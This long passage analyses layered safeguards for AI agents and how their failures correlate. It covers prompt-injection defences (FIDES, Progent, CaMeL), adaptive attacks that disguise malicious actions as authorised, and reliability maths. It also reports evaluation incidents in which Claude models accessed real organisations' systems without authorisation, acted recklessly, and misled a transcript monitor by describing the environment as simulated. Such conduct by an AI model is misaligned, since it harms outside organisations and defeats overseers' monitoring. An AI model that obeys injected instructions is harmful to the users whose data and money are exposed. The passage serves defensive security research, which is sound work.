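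The systems that track data also depend on where their labels come from. In FIDES, each tool labels the data it returns. A company database search might mark its results as secret and trusted, while a web search would mark its results as public and untrusted. LaunchSafe calls this assignment of origins the trusted base of the approach and found it under-specified in every system it surveyed. It also reports that the version of FIDES that developers deploy treats data as trusted if its label is forgotten. The office agent's gate had the same dangerous default when the component that attaches labels broke.

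All the systems also trust the user. FIDES normally labels the user's message as trusted and public, and Progent assumes the user's request is harmless when it writes its first set of rules. But users often paste text from elsewhere. If an employee copies a supplier's email into a request and the email contains hidden instructions, the system trusts those instructions as if the employee had written them.

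Suppose the company puts both FIDES and Progent around its office agent. Judging by their designs, one would back up the other against some failures but not others, even though they look like two layers because they share little code and work on different principles.

| What goes wrong | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes in text with hidden instructions | Treats the instructions as trusted | May write rules that allow them |
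| A tool labels a malicious web page as trusted | Allows the page to influence actions | Is unaffected, because it uses no labels |
| A malicious web page changes the amount of a necessary payment | Blocks it if the policy requires a trusted amount | Allows it unless a rule fixes the amount |
| A developer connects a tool to neither gate | Does not check the tool | Does not check the tool |
| Hidden text distorts a summary that the employee reads | Does not correct the summary | Does not correct the summary |

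Progent and FIDES back each other up when a FIDES label is wrong or a Progent rule is too loose. For pasted text, they are probably duplicates unless someone has added a fixed rule that forbids the action whatever the user asks. Progent supports such rules, and its language model cannot override them.

The last row matters for the earlier example in which a bank phones an employee before moving money. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks on the text an agent produces, and CaMeL excludes them too. Neither gate can therefore ensure that the employee has an accurate summary when the bank calls.

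Some tasks are difficult for all these designs because they require the agent to act on untrusted content. For example, an employee may ask it to read an email and, if the email is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. CaMeL and RTBAS can ask the user to approve such an action, but people who receive many requests may start approving them without looking. FIDES offers a narrower exception, in which the quarantined model can return only "yes" or "no" and a policy may allow that answer to influence an action. An attacker can still make the model give the wrong answer but cannot supply a new recipient or instruction.

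### Who writes Progent's rules

Progent's gate is deterministic, so the same rules and request always produce the same decision. But a language model writes the rules, and some of the text it bases them on may come from an attacker.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow it only to find that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes rules for reading messages and posting to Slack. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the policy-writing model, it may propose a rule that allows the agent to send email.

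Progent uses a solver, a program that works out logical consequences, to compare the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only actions the old ones allowed, Progent accepts them automatically. If they allow anything more, a person or a program must approve the change. This guarantees that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker controls every word the policy-writing model proposes after the first set of rules.

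However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the approval. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approval step cannot have produced this improvement, since it refused nothing. Security depended instead on the language model writing suitable rules and the software enforcing them. A user who reviewed every expansion carefully would add a backup, and Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

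### An independent test of Progent

LaunchSafe tried to exploit the policy-writing model. It ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. It used AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office-work tasks, with eight user tasks from each group and all of that group's injected goals. LaunchSafe ran the agent without a defence, then with Progent against AgentDojo's usual attack, and then with Progent against its own attack. Its own attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that was already authorised, in the hope that the policy-writing model would allow it.

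The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, usual attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office-work tasks don't test Progent, because the attacks failed even without it. The small model usually read the hidden instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Without those tasks, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%, so the relative improvement is much the same but the remaining risk is higher.

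The banking results are the clearest evidence that Progent helps, because the agent completed 31.9% of its tasks under attack with and without Progent, while successful attacks fell by a factor of ten. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was getting less done overall. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task.

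The adapted attack probably did worse on the Slack tasks because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. LaunchSafe acknowledges this, so it does not take the 2.6% as proof that Progent can resist a determined attacker. It tested one hand-written attack on one weak model, and did not try to optimise the attack automatically or to reach the attacker's goal using only actions the rules already allowed. Shi and colleagues had found similar success rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, for their own adapted attacks on a stronger model.

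### Separate axes and combined conditions

*enclawed* is a hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, for banks, hospitals and other organisations with regulated data. Its developer, Alfredo Metere, has built only the secrecy axis so far, because disclosure is the main risk in those settings. A separate integrity axis might use the same code. Each enclawed label combines a secrecy rank with a set of compartments, and a single component compares labels. If that component also checked integrity, it would be load-bearing for both the secrecy and integrity models.

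Several of enclawed's other protections also depend on a single setting, which the program reads once at startup. In strict mode, it refuses unsigned modules, unapproved network destinations and servers that cannot prove their identity. In the default mode, it only warns about such modules and servers, and does not enforce the list of approved destinations. An administrator who forgot to select strict mode would lose all three protections.

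Where enclawed has two safeguards for one purpose, they back each other up against some failures but not others. One safeguard controls the standard function for fetching a web address, and another controls the lower-level network connections beneath it. If an extension avoids the standard function, the lower-level control still applies. But both controls work only inside the assistant's own process, so neither covers a separate program that the assistant starts. Metere points this out and tells organisations that need stronger protection to add controls in the operating system. enclawed also scans outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers and classification markings. The scanner does not use the secrecy labels, so it can catch a card number in a file wrongly labelled as public. But it would miss a paraphrased secret, because it only matches patterns.

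A designer could instead put every goal into one statement, using a method from cryptography. Cryptographers define security as a game in which an imaginary attacker has certain powers, such as choosing some of the text that a system reads. The attacker wins by making the system violate a condition. For the office agent, the condition might be that each response reveals no secret, follows no untrusted instruction and completes the employee's task. We can write it as

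φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃,

where φ₁ stands for confidentiality, φ₂ for integrity and φ₃ for availability. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an attacker who defeats any one of the three wins the game.

Unlike Bell-LaPadula and Biba, this combined condition covers availability. A gate that blocks every action therefore loses the game, because the employee's task is left unfinished. But the condition is harder to check, because no program can determine in general whether a response is useful.

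Although φ is a single condition, different mechanisms can enforce its parts. One language model might write a plan to complete the task, and a separate checker might reject any plan that reveals a secret or follows an untrusted instruction. If both work correctly, they satisfy the whole condition. But the checker is load-bearing for both confidentiality and integrity, because nothing else stops a bad plan that it accepts. If the company used a separate checker for each goal, a fault in one checker would affect only that goal, but each goal would still have only one layer of defence.

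### Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity evaluations

Safeguards can depend on each other even when they share no code. Anthropic found an example in its tests of how well Claude models can attack computer systems. In each test, a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that some of the test environments, built by an outside partner, had internet access by mistake. Models had then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, and later a fourth among transcripts that its search had missed.

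In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Several of its other precautions made sense only if that configuration was correct.

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, including classifiers (programs that detect and block prohibited cyber activity). These would have made the tests impossible because they react to the instructions for the exercise. In July, Anthropic wrote that running without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic therefore justified removing one layer of defence by relying on another, the environment's isolation.

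The prompt also depended on that isolation. It described the exercise as a simulation without internet access but did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Once the machines had internet access, this description was false and gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment.

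Monitoring might have revealed the mistake, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked every route to the internet before the tests. Anthropic listed such checks and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The only remaining defence was the models' own restraint. In July, Anthropic thought that the models had mostly acted on a false belief because the prompt had misinformed them. By September, it had concluded that they had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The models' training was therefore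 a separate layer with its own faults, although the incorrect prompt made those faults more dangerous. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

The false claim about a simulation could also mislead other safeguards. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reads transcripts after a run would have caught the incidents. In the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of actions because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It caught the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, in which the model recognised that its target was a real company. The monitor was a useful backup for some failures, but it could fail together with a model that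 falsely claimed to be in a simulation.

Anthropic has since added or strengthened several layers:

- A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk internal cyber tests run in stronger isolation, and Anthropic uses its own models to search for ways out.
- Partners must verify the environment before every evaluation, which by default means no internet access. They must also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.
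- Each prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- Partners must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test, and stop the test if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.
- Monitoring after the fact covers most other internal use of Anthropic's most advanced models as agents.

Axios reported on 1 September that Anthropic had resumed most of the work it had paused, under new safeguards (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

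The new classifier looks for signs of internet access during the test, so it can act even if somebody misconfigures the environment. Anthropic found that it reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but this is weaker evidence than success on new cases would be, because Anthropic built the classifier in response to the same incidents.

Some of the new layers still share a source of information. The model's prompt specifies which targets are in scope, and the live monitor receives a description of the same scope. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. If a future description identified its target only by such a name, the model and the monitor could both mistake the real company for the permitted target. Partners could reduce this risk by listing the exact network addresses of the test machines and having somebody else verify them.

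## How much does another layer add when layers can fail together?

A monitor that relies on the same description as the model it watches can still catch many of the model's mistakes. How much protection it adds depends on how often both are wrong about the same cases. Engineers have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear plants and aircraft software, and much of the answer comes from simple arithmetic.

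### From multiplication to an exact formula

If two filters each miss 10% of malicious emails and their failures are independent, only 1% of the emails get past both. A third independent filter with the same miss rate would bring this down to 0.1%. Under the same assumption, two shutdown systems that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together only once in a million.

If layers always failed independently, we could build a system as reliable as we liked out of unreliable parts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call such claims "largely mathematical curiosities" because components rarely, if ever, fail completely independently. The second filter misses 10% of all malicious emails, but it may miss more of the ones that reach it, because they have already fooled another filter and may be unusually deceptive.

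Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two filters. The joint miss rate is then exactly

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate for independent filters, and the rest of the formula corrects for dependence. Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two filters' lists of results, where each list has a 1 for each email the filter misses and a 0 for each one it catches. The standard deviations of the lists are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Multiplying phi by both gives the covariance, and Littlewood and colleagues write the correction in that form. The formula holds whatever the reason for the correlation.

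The table applies it to two pairs of safeguards, one much more reliable than the other.

| Phi | Joint miss rate if each misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |

A phi of 0.1 roughly doubles the joint miss rate of the weaker pair but raises that of the more reliable pair about a hundredfold. The multiplication argument is therefore most misleading for very reliable safeguards, which are also the ones people make the most ambitious claims about.

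Phi can be hard to interpret when the miss rates differ. If one filter misses 10% of emails and the other 1%, phi cannot be higher than about 0.3. At that value, the worse filter misses every email that the better one misses, so it adds nothing. But for two filters that each miss 10%, the same phi means each catches 63% of what the other misses.

With three or more safeguards, knowing phi for every pair isn't enough to work out how often they all fail together. Suppose three filters each miss half of all emails, with a phi of 0 between any two of them. If all three filters were independent, 12.5% of emails would get past all of them, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 25%.

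### When failures have a shared cause

Engineers often describe common-cause failure with a single number, the beta factor (β). Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, when one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. If each of n layers fails with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

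βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The term βp is the probability that the shared cause occurs and disables every layer. The other term is the probability that all the layers fail at the same time from separate causes.

Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause disables all three 1% of the time, and each layer fails for its own reasons another 9% of the time. All three therefore fail together about 0.01 + 0.09³, or 1.07%, of the time, which is more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently.

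| Number of layers | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared | A twentieth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.40% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.51% |

A fourth layer hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Halving the shared part lowers the rate for three layers to 0.59%, which no number of extra layers could do. If the company in the earlier example ran its office agent's gate on three servers that all relied on one component to attach labels, it would gain more from making that component reliable than from buying a fourth server.

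Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne and colleagues, which reports that data exist for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4, so a β of 0.1 is not pessimistic. The study considers a system that works as long as two of its three components do, and that must fail no more than once in a thousand times. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if the components were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time after allowing for common causes.

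Littlewood doubts that β stays the same as components improve, since better engineering may remove the separate faults and leave the shared ones. Suppose that in the three-layer example, extra testing halves the separate failures from 9% to 4.5% but leaves the shared cause unchanged. Each layer then fails 5.5% of the time instead of 10%, but all three still fail together 1.01% of the time, compared with 1.07% before.

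### Why separately written programs fail together

The beta factor can model failures caused by a flood or a shared bug, but safeguards with no parts in common can also fail together. Software engineers discovered this through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The engineers hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

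Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this is not enough. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which later writers called the difficulty of x. If we choose two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other, the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

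joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The squared average is what multiplying would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So even separate teams should expect their programs to fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another. If the two sets are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

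The effect is much larger when a few cases are far harder than the rest. Suppose that 90% of malicious emails are crude and 10% are cunning, and that separately built filters each miss 5% of the crude ones and 55% of the cunning ones. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Two of them miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%

of the emails, more than three times the 1% that multiplication gives. Only a tenth of all the malicious emails are cunning, but more than half of those that get past one filter are. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same effect in safety equipment. When one channel fails, we have more reason to think that the demand was a difficult one, and therefore that the other channel will fail too.

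Extra layers help more when filters fail together on cunning emails than when they share a fault. With cunning emails, a third filter would reduce the joint miss rate from 3.25% to about 1.7%, and a fourth to 0.9%, because each new filter catches 45% of the cunning emails that reach it. If a shared fault caused the same 3.25%, a third filter would reduce it only to about 2.8%, and a fourth to 2.7%. The first two filters would have the same miss rates and the same phi in both cases, so a company could not decide from these figures alone whether to buy a third.

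Voting systems are more sensitive to shared failures, because a majority of the programs has to be right. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, assuming a spread of difficulty that they thought reasonable. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently. If 60% of the possible programs fail on a particular input, adding programs even makes the vote more likely to get that input wrong.

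### Different methods can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way, so that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and

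joint failure rate = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose one email filter examines wording and another examines links. Half of malicious emails have suspicious wording, and the other half have suspicious links. The wording filter misses 2% of the emails with suspicious wording and 18% of those with suspicious links, while the link filter does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. Two separately built wording filters would miss 1.64%.

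However, nobody should assume negative correlation in advance, since Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify claiming it for a real system. They note that a calculation from one set of experimental programs gave a positive correlation, while another gave a negative one in a rather contrived case. A method with unusual strengths may also be so much worse overall that two programs written with the better method would be safer than one written with each.

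### Correlation without a shared mechanism

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the programs' failures are correlated even though the programs share no code and the teams never communicate. A positive phi therefore doesn't prove that there is a shared core. The remedy depends on the cause. If two protections fail together because both use a broken labelling component, the company should repair that component or add a backup for it. If two filters fail together because some emails are well disguised, there may be nothing to repair, and the company needs a different kind of filter.

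A phi of zero does not prove that two safeguards have no shared core, either. They may run on the same server and show no correlation in a month of tests during which the server never fails. Phi reflects only the causes of failure that occurred during the tests, so an auditor has to examine how the safeguards work as well as their records.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.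 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. The programmers' shared background does not explain these joint failures, because all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

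Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. Although all four programs contained this mistake, it made more than one fail together on only eight inputs. Other programmers, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible arrangements. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. If we count only these failures, phi is about 0.4, yet the program with 231 failures would have been useless as a backup for the other.

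Having several versions still helped. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate for the vote, based on their individual failure rates, would have been about 0.0001%. Results also varied a great deal around the average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

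Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticised the experiment as a small class project with inadequate testing. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

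Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Many of the faults that made their programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the code. They also found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA-led team had since analysed 20 programs written at four universities with a method close to the one the critics recommended. That team had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

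The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply because it directly addresses the claim that a better process would have changed the outcome. But all these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set, and did not argue that N-version programming is useless.

Cost was long a major obstacle to such projects because every extra version needed another team. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But the difficult inputs are still difficult, and programs written by one language model may share even more mistakes than programs written by 27 students.

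An engineer could test the combined system directly instead of estimating how often its layers fail together, but this takes many tests if failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, an engineer must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For once in a million, it must handle about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Testing takes far fewer trials for safeguards that miss several percent of cases, as many of those around AI models do.

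### Fukushima and the single-failure criterion

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. Emergency generators started, but the tsunami that followed flooded the site. Several reactors lost the power they needed for cooling, and three reactor cores melted. The generators were backups for the grid, and for each other if one broke down, but having several gave no extra protection against a flood that reached them all.

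Nuclear designers decide how much redundancy a system needs mainly by applying the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working if any one of its components fails. Two generators in the same basement can meet this criterion because either can fail without cutting off the power. The criterion doesn't require the designer to consider whether a single event could disable both. An article in Nuclear Engineering International describes it as a rudimentary form of defence in depth that proved inadequate at Fukushima, because the tsunami was an overwhelming common cause of failure.

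Engineers had long known about this weakness, which was the reason for earlier rules about the complete loss of a plant's AC power and about reactors that fail to shut down automatically. But the nuclear industry had not improved the criterion systematically. Some plant designs accounted for single failures that hardly mattered for safety and left out combinations of failures that did.

In the beta-factor model, βp was the probability of a wave high enough to flood the generators. A higher sea wall or a generator further uphill would have lowered it, but another generator in the same place would not. Similar dependencies can be harder to see in control systems. In *Challenges in Defence in Depth and I&C architectures*, Tommila and Papakonstantinou (2016) warn that a plant's main and backup control systems may both operate the same valves or motors.

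Applying the single-failure criterion to everything would not help. According to Nuclear Engineering International, indiscriminate redundancy would be very expensive and could make plants less safe, because more complex systems can fail in ways nobody predicted.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

Unlike a tsunami, attackers can study a set of defences and choose their methods accordingly. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the mathematics of diverse software to security. The rate at which two defences both miss an attack is an average over all possible attacks, weighted by how often each one occurs, and attackers control those weights.

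The estimate that the two filters together miss 3.25% of malicious emails assumes that only one in ten is cunning. An attacker who sends only cunning emails will get 30.25% of them past both filters. An attacker who finds one message that both filters always miss, and sends only that, will succeed every time. Such a message would seldom turn up by chance, so a miss rate estimated from past emails may be far too low for the next attack.

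Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find the addresses of websites. The system is meant to work as long as one server does, and the servers are in different parts of the world, so fires and floods are very unlikely to disable them all. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. But if they all run software with the same hidden flaw, it takes hardly any more. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the whole system through a single server, in which case each extra server adds another way in.

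Littlewood and Strigini argue that the value of redundancy against a deliberate attack depends on the type of attack. They disagree with some security experts, who conclude from such cases that it is useless. They also argue that probabilities have a place in security, because the defender has to decide which defences to buy without knowing exactly what will happen next, even though the attacker may know.

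They advise anyone choosing two intrusion detectors (programs that look for signs of a break-in) to find out how well each one detects each type of attack and choose a pair in which one is strong where the other is weak, rather than simply buying the two with the best average scores. The wording filter and the link filter are such a pair. Together they miss 0.36% of the emails with suspicious wording and the same share of those with suspicious links, so an attacker gains nothing by switching from one kind to the other. Two wording filters would miss 3.24% of the emails with suspicious links, and an attacker who noticed this would send only those.

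A buyer who compares only averages will miss this difference, so it is safer to judge a pair of filters by the type of attack it handles worst. That comparison still covers only the types somebody has thought to test. For example, a polite email with no links that asks an employee to phone a number about an unpaid invoice might get past both filters.

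## Do the safeguards stacked around AI models fail independently?

Advice on protecting AI agents often assumes that safeguards fail independently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, recommends "multiple independent controls at different layers, each covering the failure modes of the others". Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption. One found that fixed rules and a language model mostly miss different dangerous actions, while two language models often miss the same ones. The other found that testing each safeguard separately made a whole stack look safer, and less of a nuisance to its users, than it was.

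### One rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared five gates that check an agent's action before it goes ahead. One gate was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were LLM judges, language models that decide whether an action is acceptable. Three were Claude models from Anthropic, and Yang's records list the fourth as GPT-5.5. Every gate answered "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" refers the action to a person.

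The test set contained 1,119 actions, mostly commands and code, each labelled with the correct answer. Yang measured miss rates on the 560 actions that a gate should block. The judges did not see the actions' descriptions, many of which revealed the threat.

If a miss means answering "allow" or "warn" to a dangerous action, the rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions and Claude Opus missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% (7 actions), close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Claude Haiku also missed 10.5%, so if its failures were independent of Opus's, both models would miss 1.1%. They both missed 5.2% (29 actions). The phi coefficient between the two judges' misses is about 0.43, and each caught only about half of what the other missed.

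### Converting joint misses into layers

To compare stacks whose members differ in accuracy, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. The answer is the number of multiplication-equivalent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, g is √(p₁p₂). The formula follows from the fact that n independent layers, each with a miss rate of g, would have a joint miss rate of gⁿ.

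Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so g is 0.1054. Their joint miss rate was 29/560, or 0.0518, which gives

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

The two judges therefore gave as much protection as 1.32 independent layers. For Opus and the rules, g is 0.1188 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, so n is 2.06. A value above 2 means the pair failed together less often than two independent layers would, but with only seven joint misses, the difference could easily be chance.

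A pair can score more than 1 even if one layer contributes nothing. Suppose one filter misses 10% of emails and a better filter misses 1%, all of which the first also misses. The first filter then adds nothing, but n is 1.33. Yang calls this the floor, the lowest possible score for those miss rates, and reports it beside each result. The floor is 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates.

The next table uses Yang's strict definition, under which a gate misses a dangerous action unless it answers "block".

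| Stack | Floor | Equivalent layers | Joint misses out of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.02 to 1.17 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 27 to 53 |
| The three Claude judges | 1.13 | 1.46 | 32 |
| All four judges | 1.13 | 1.65 | 19 |
| The rules and one judge | 1.01 to 1.09 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 7 to 14 |
| The rules and all four judges | 1.14 | 2.77 | 2 |

The rules combined with any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. The median phi was 0.01 between the rules and a judge, and 0.43 between two judges. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this pattern when two methods find different cases difficult. The figure for all five gates is very uncertain because it depends on just two joint misses.

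### A better layer that added nothing

Developers usually report how accurate a gate is on its own, but Yang found that this is a poor guide to what the gate adds to a stack. Yang took each possible trio from the four judges and counted how many of the dangerous actions it missed would be caught by the rules or by the remaining judge. Under the strict definition, the rules caught between 17 and 28 of these actions, while the remaining judge caught between 0 and 13.

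Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The larger rule set caught the same leaked actions as before, so none of the four stacks improved. Nearly all the dangerous actions that the pack newly blocked had already been caught by every judge. By contrast, a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, caught two or three that each trio had missed. Yang doesn't conclude that extra rules are always redundant, since this was only one pack and it changed fewer than 20 verdicts.

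The cloud pack also shows why n should not be the only measure of a stack. On the set of actions the pack affected most, the score for the rules with each judge fell, even though no additional dangerous actions got through. The score fell because the rules had become more accurate, so independent layers of the same accuracy would have done better, while the actual stack had not improved.

A high n also does not mean that a layer is effective. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of Yang's three test sets and 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud credentials, databases and other areas that the default rules were not written for. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

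The low miss rates on the other two sets probably overstate how well the rules work, because Yang's own AgentTrust project produced the rules and all three test sets. It had tuned the rules on one set and added new ones when another set exposed gaps. Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from an unrelated project, and every gate missed most of them. On a scale from 0 (the floor) to 1 (independence), pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges between 0.11 and 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules still scored higher than pairing it with another judge, but the advantage was much smaller than on Yang's own data, where pairs with the rules had scored at least 0.86.

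### Does a referral to a person count as a catch?

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other gate. If "review" counts as a catch, this judge missed 1.4% of the actions and was easily the most accurate gate. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, about average for the gates, if "review" counts as a miss.

Yang reports that counting referrals as catches reversed five conclusions, each time making the judge that referred the most cases look better. Adding that judge to the three Claude judges appeared to stop 21 more dangerous actions, but 8 of those were referrals. It also seemed to have much less in common with the Claude judges than they had with one another, but this advantage halved when referrals didn't count. Some of the five are changes of degree rather than reversals, but they are large enough to affect which gate a company would buy.

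Counting referrals as catches is reasonable if an employee promptly examines every payment that the office agent's gate refers, although the employee will miss some bad payments too. If nobody examines them, the gate has only passed the decision on. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he reports every result both with referrals counted as catches and without.

### No detected correlation is weaker than independence

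Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges are independent, though a phi close to zero might suggest it. The test required the odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2, meaning that a miss by one gate changes the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs passed after Yang corrected for multiple tests. Three of them had too few joint misses to pass even if the true odds ratio had been exactly 1.

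Yang had also planned an easier test, which required only that phi be below 0.3. All four pairings of the rules with a judge passed it. Yang rejected the test as too weak to show independence because a pair of judges that clearly failed together also passed.

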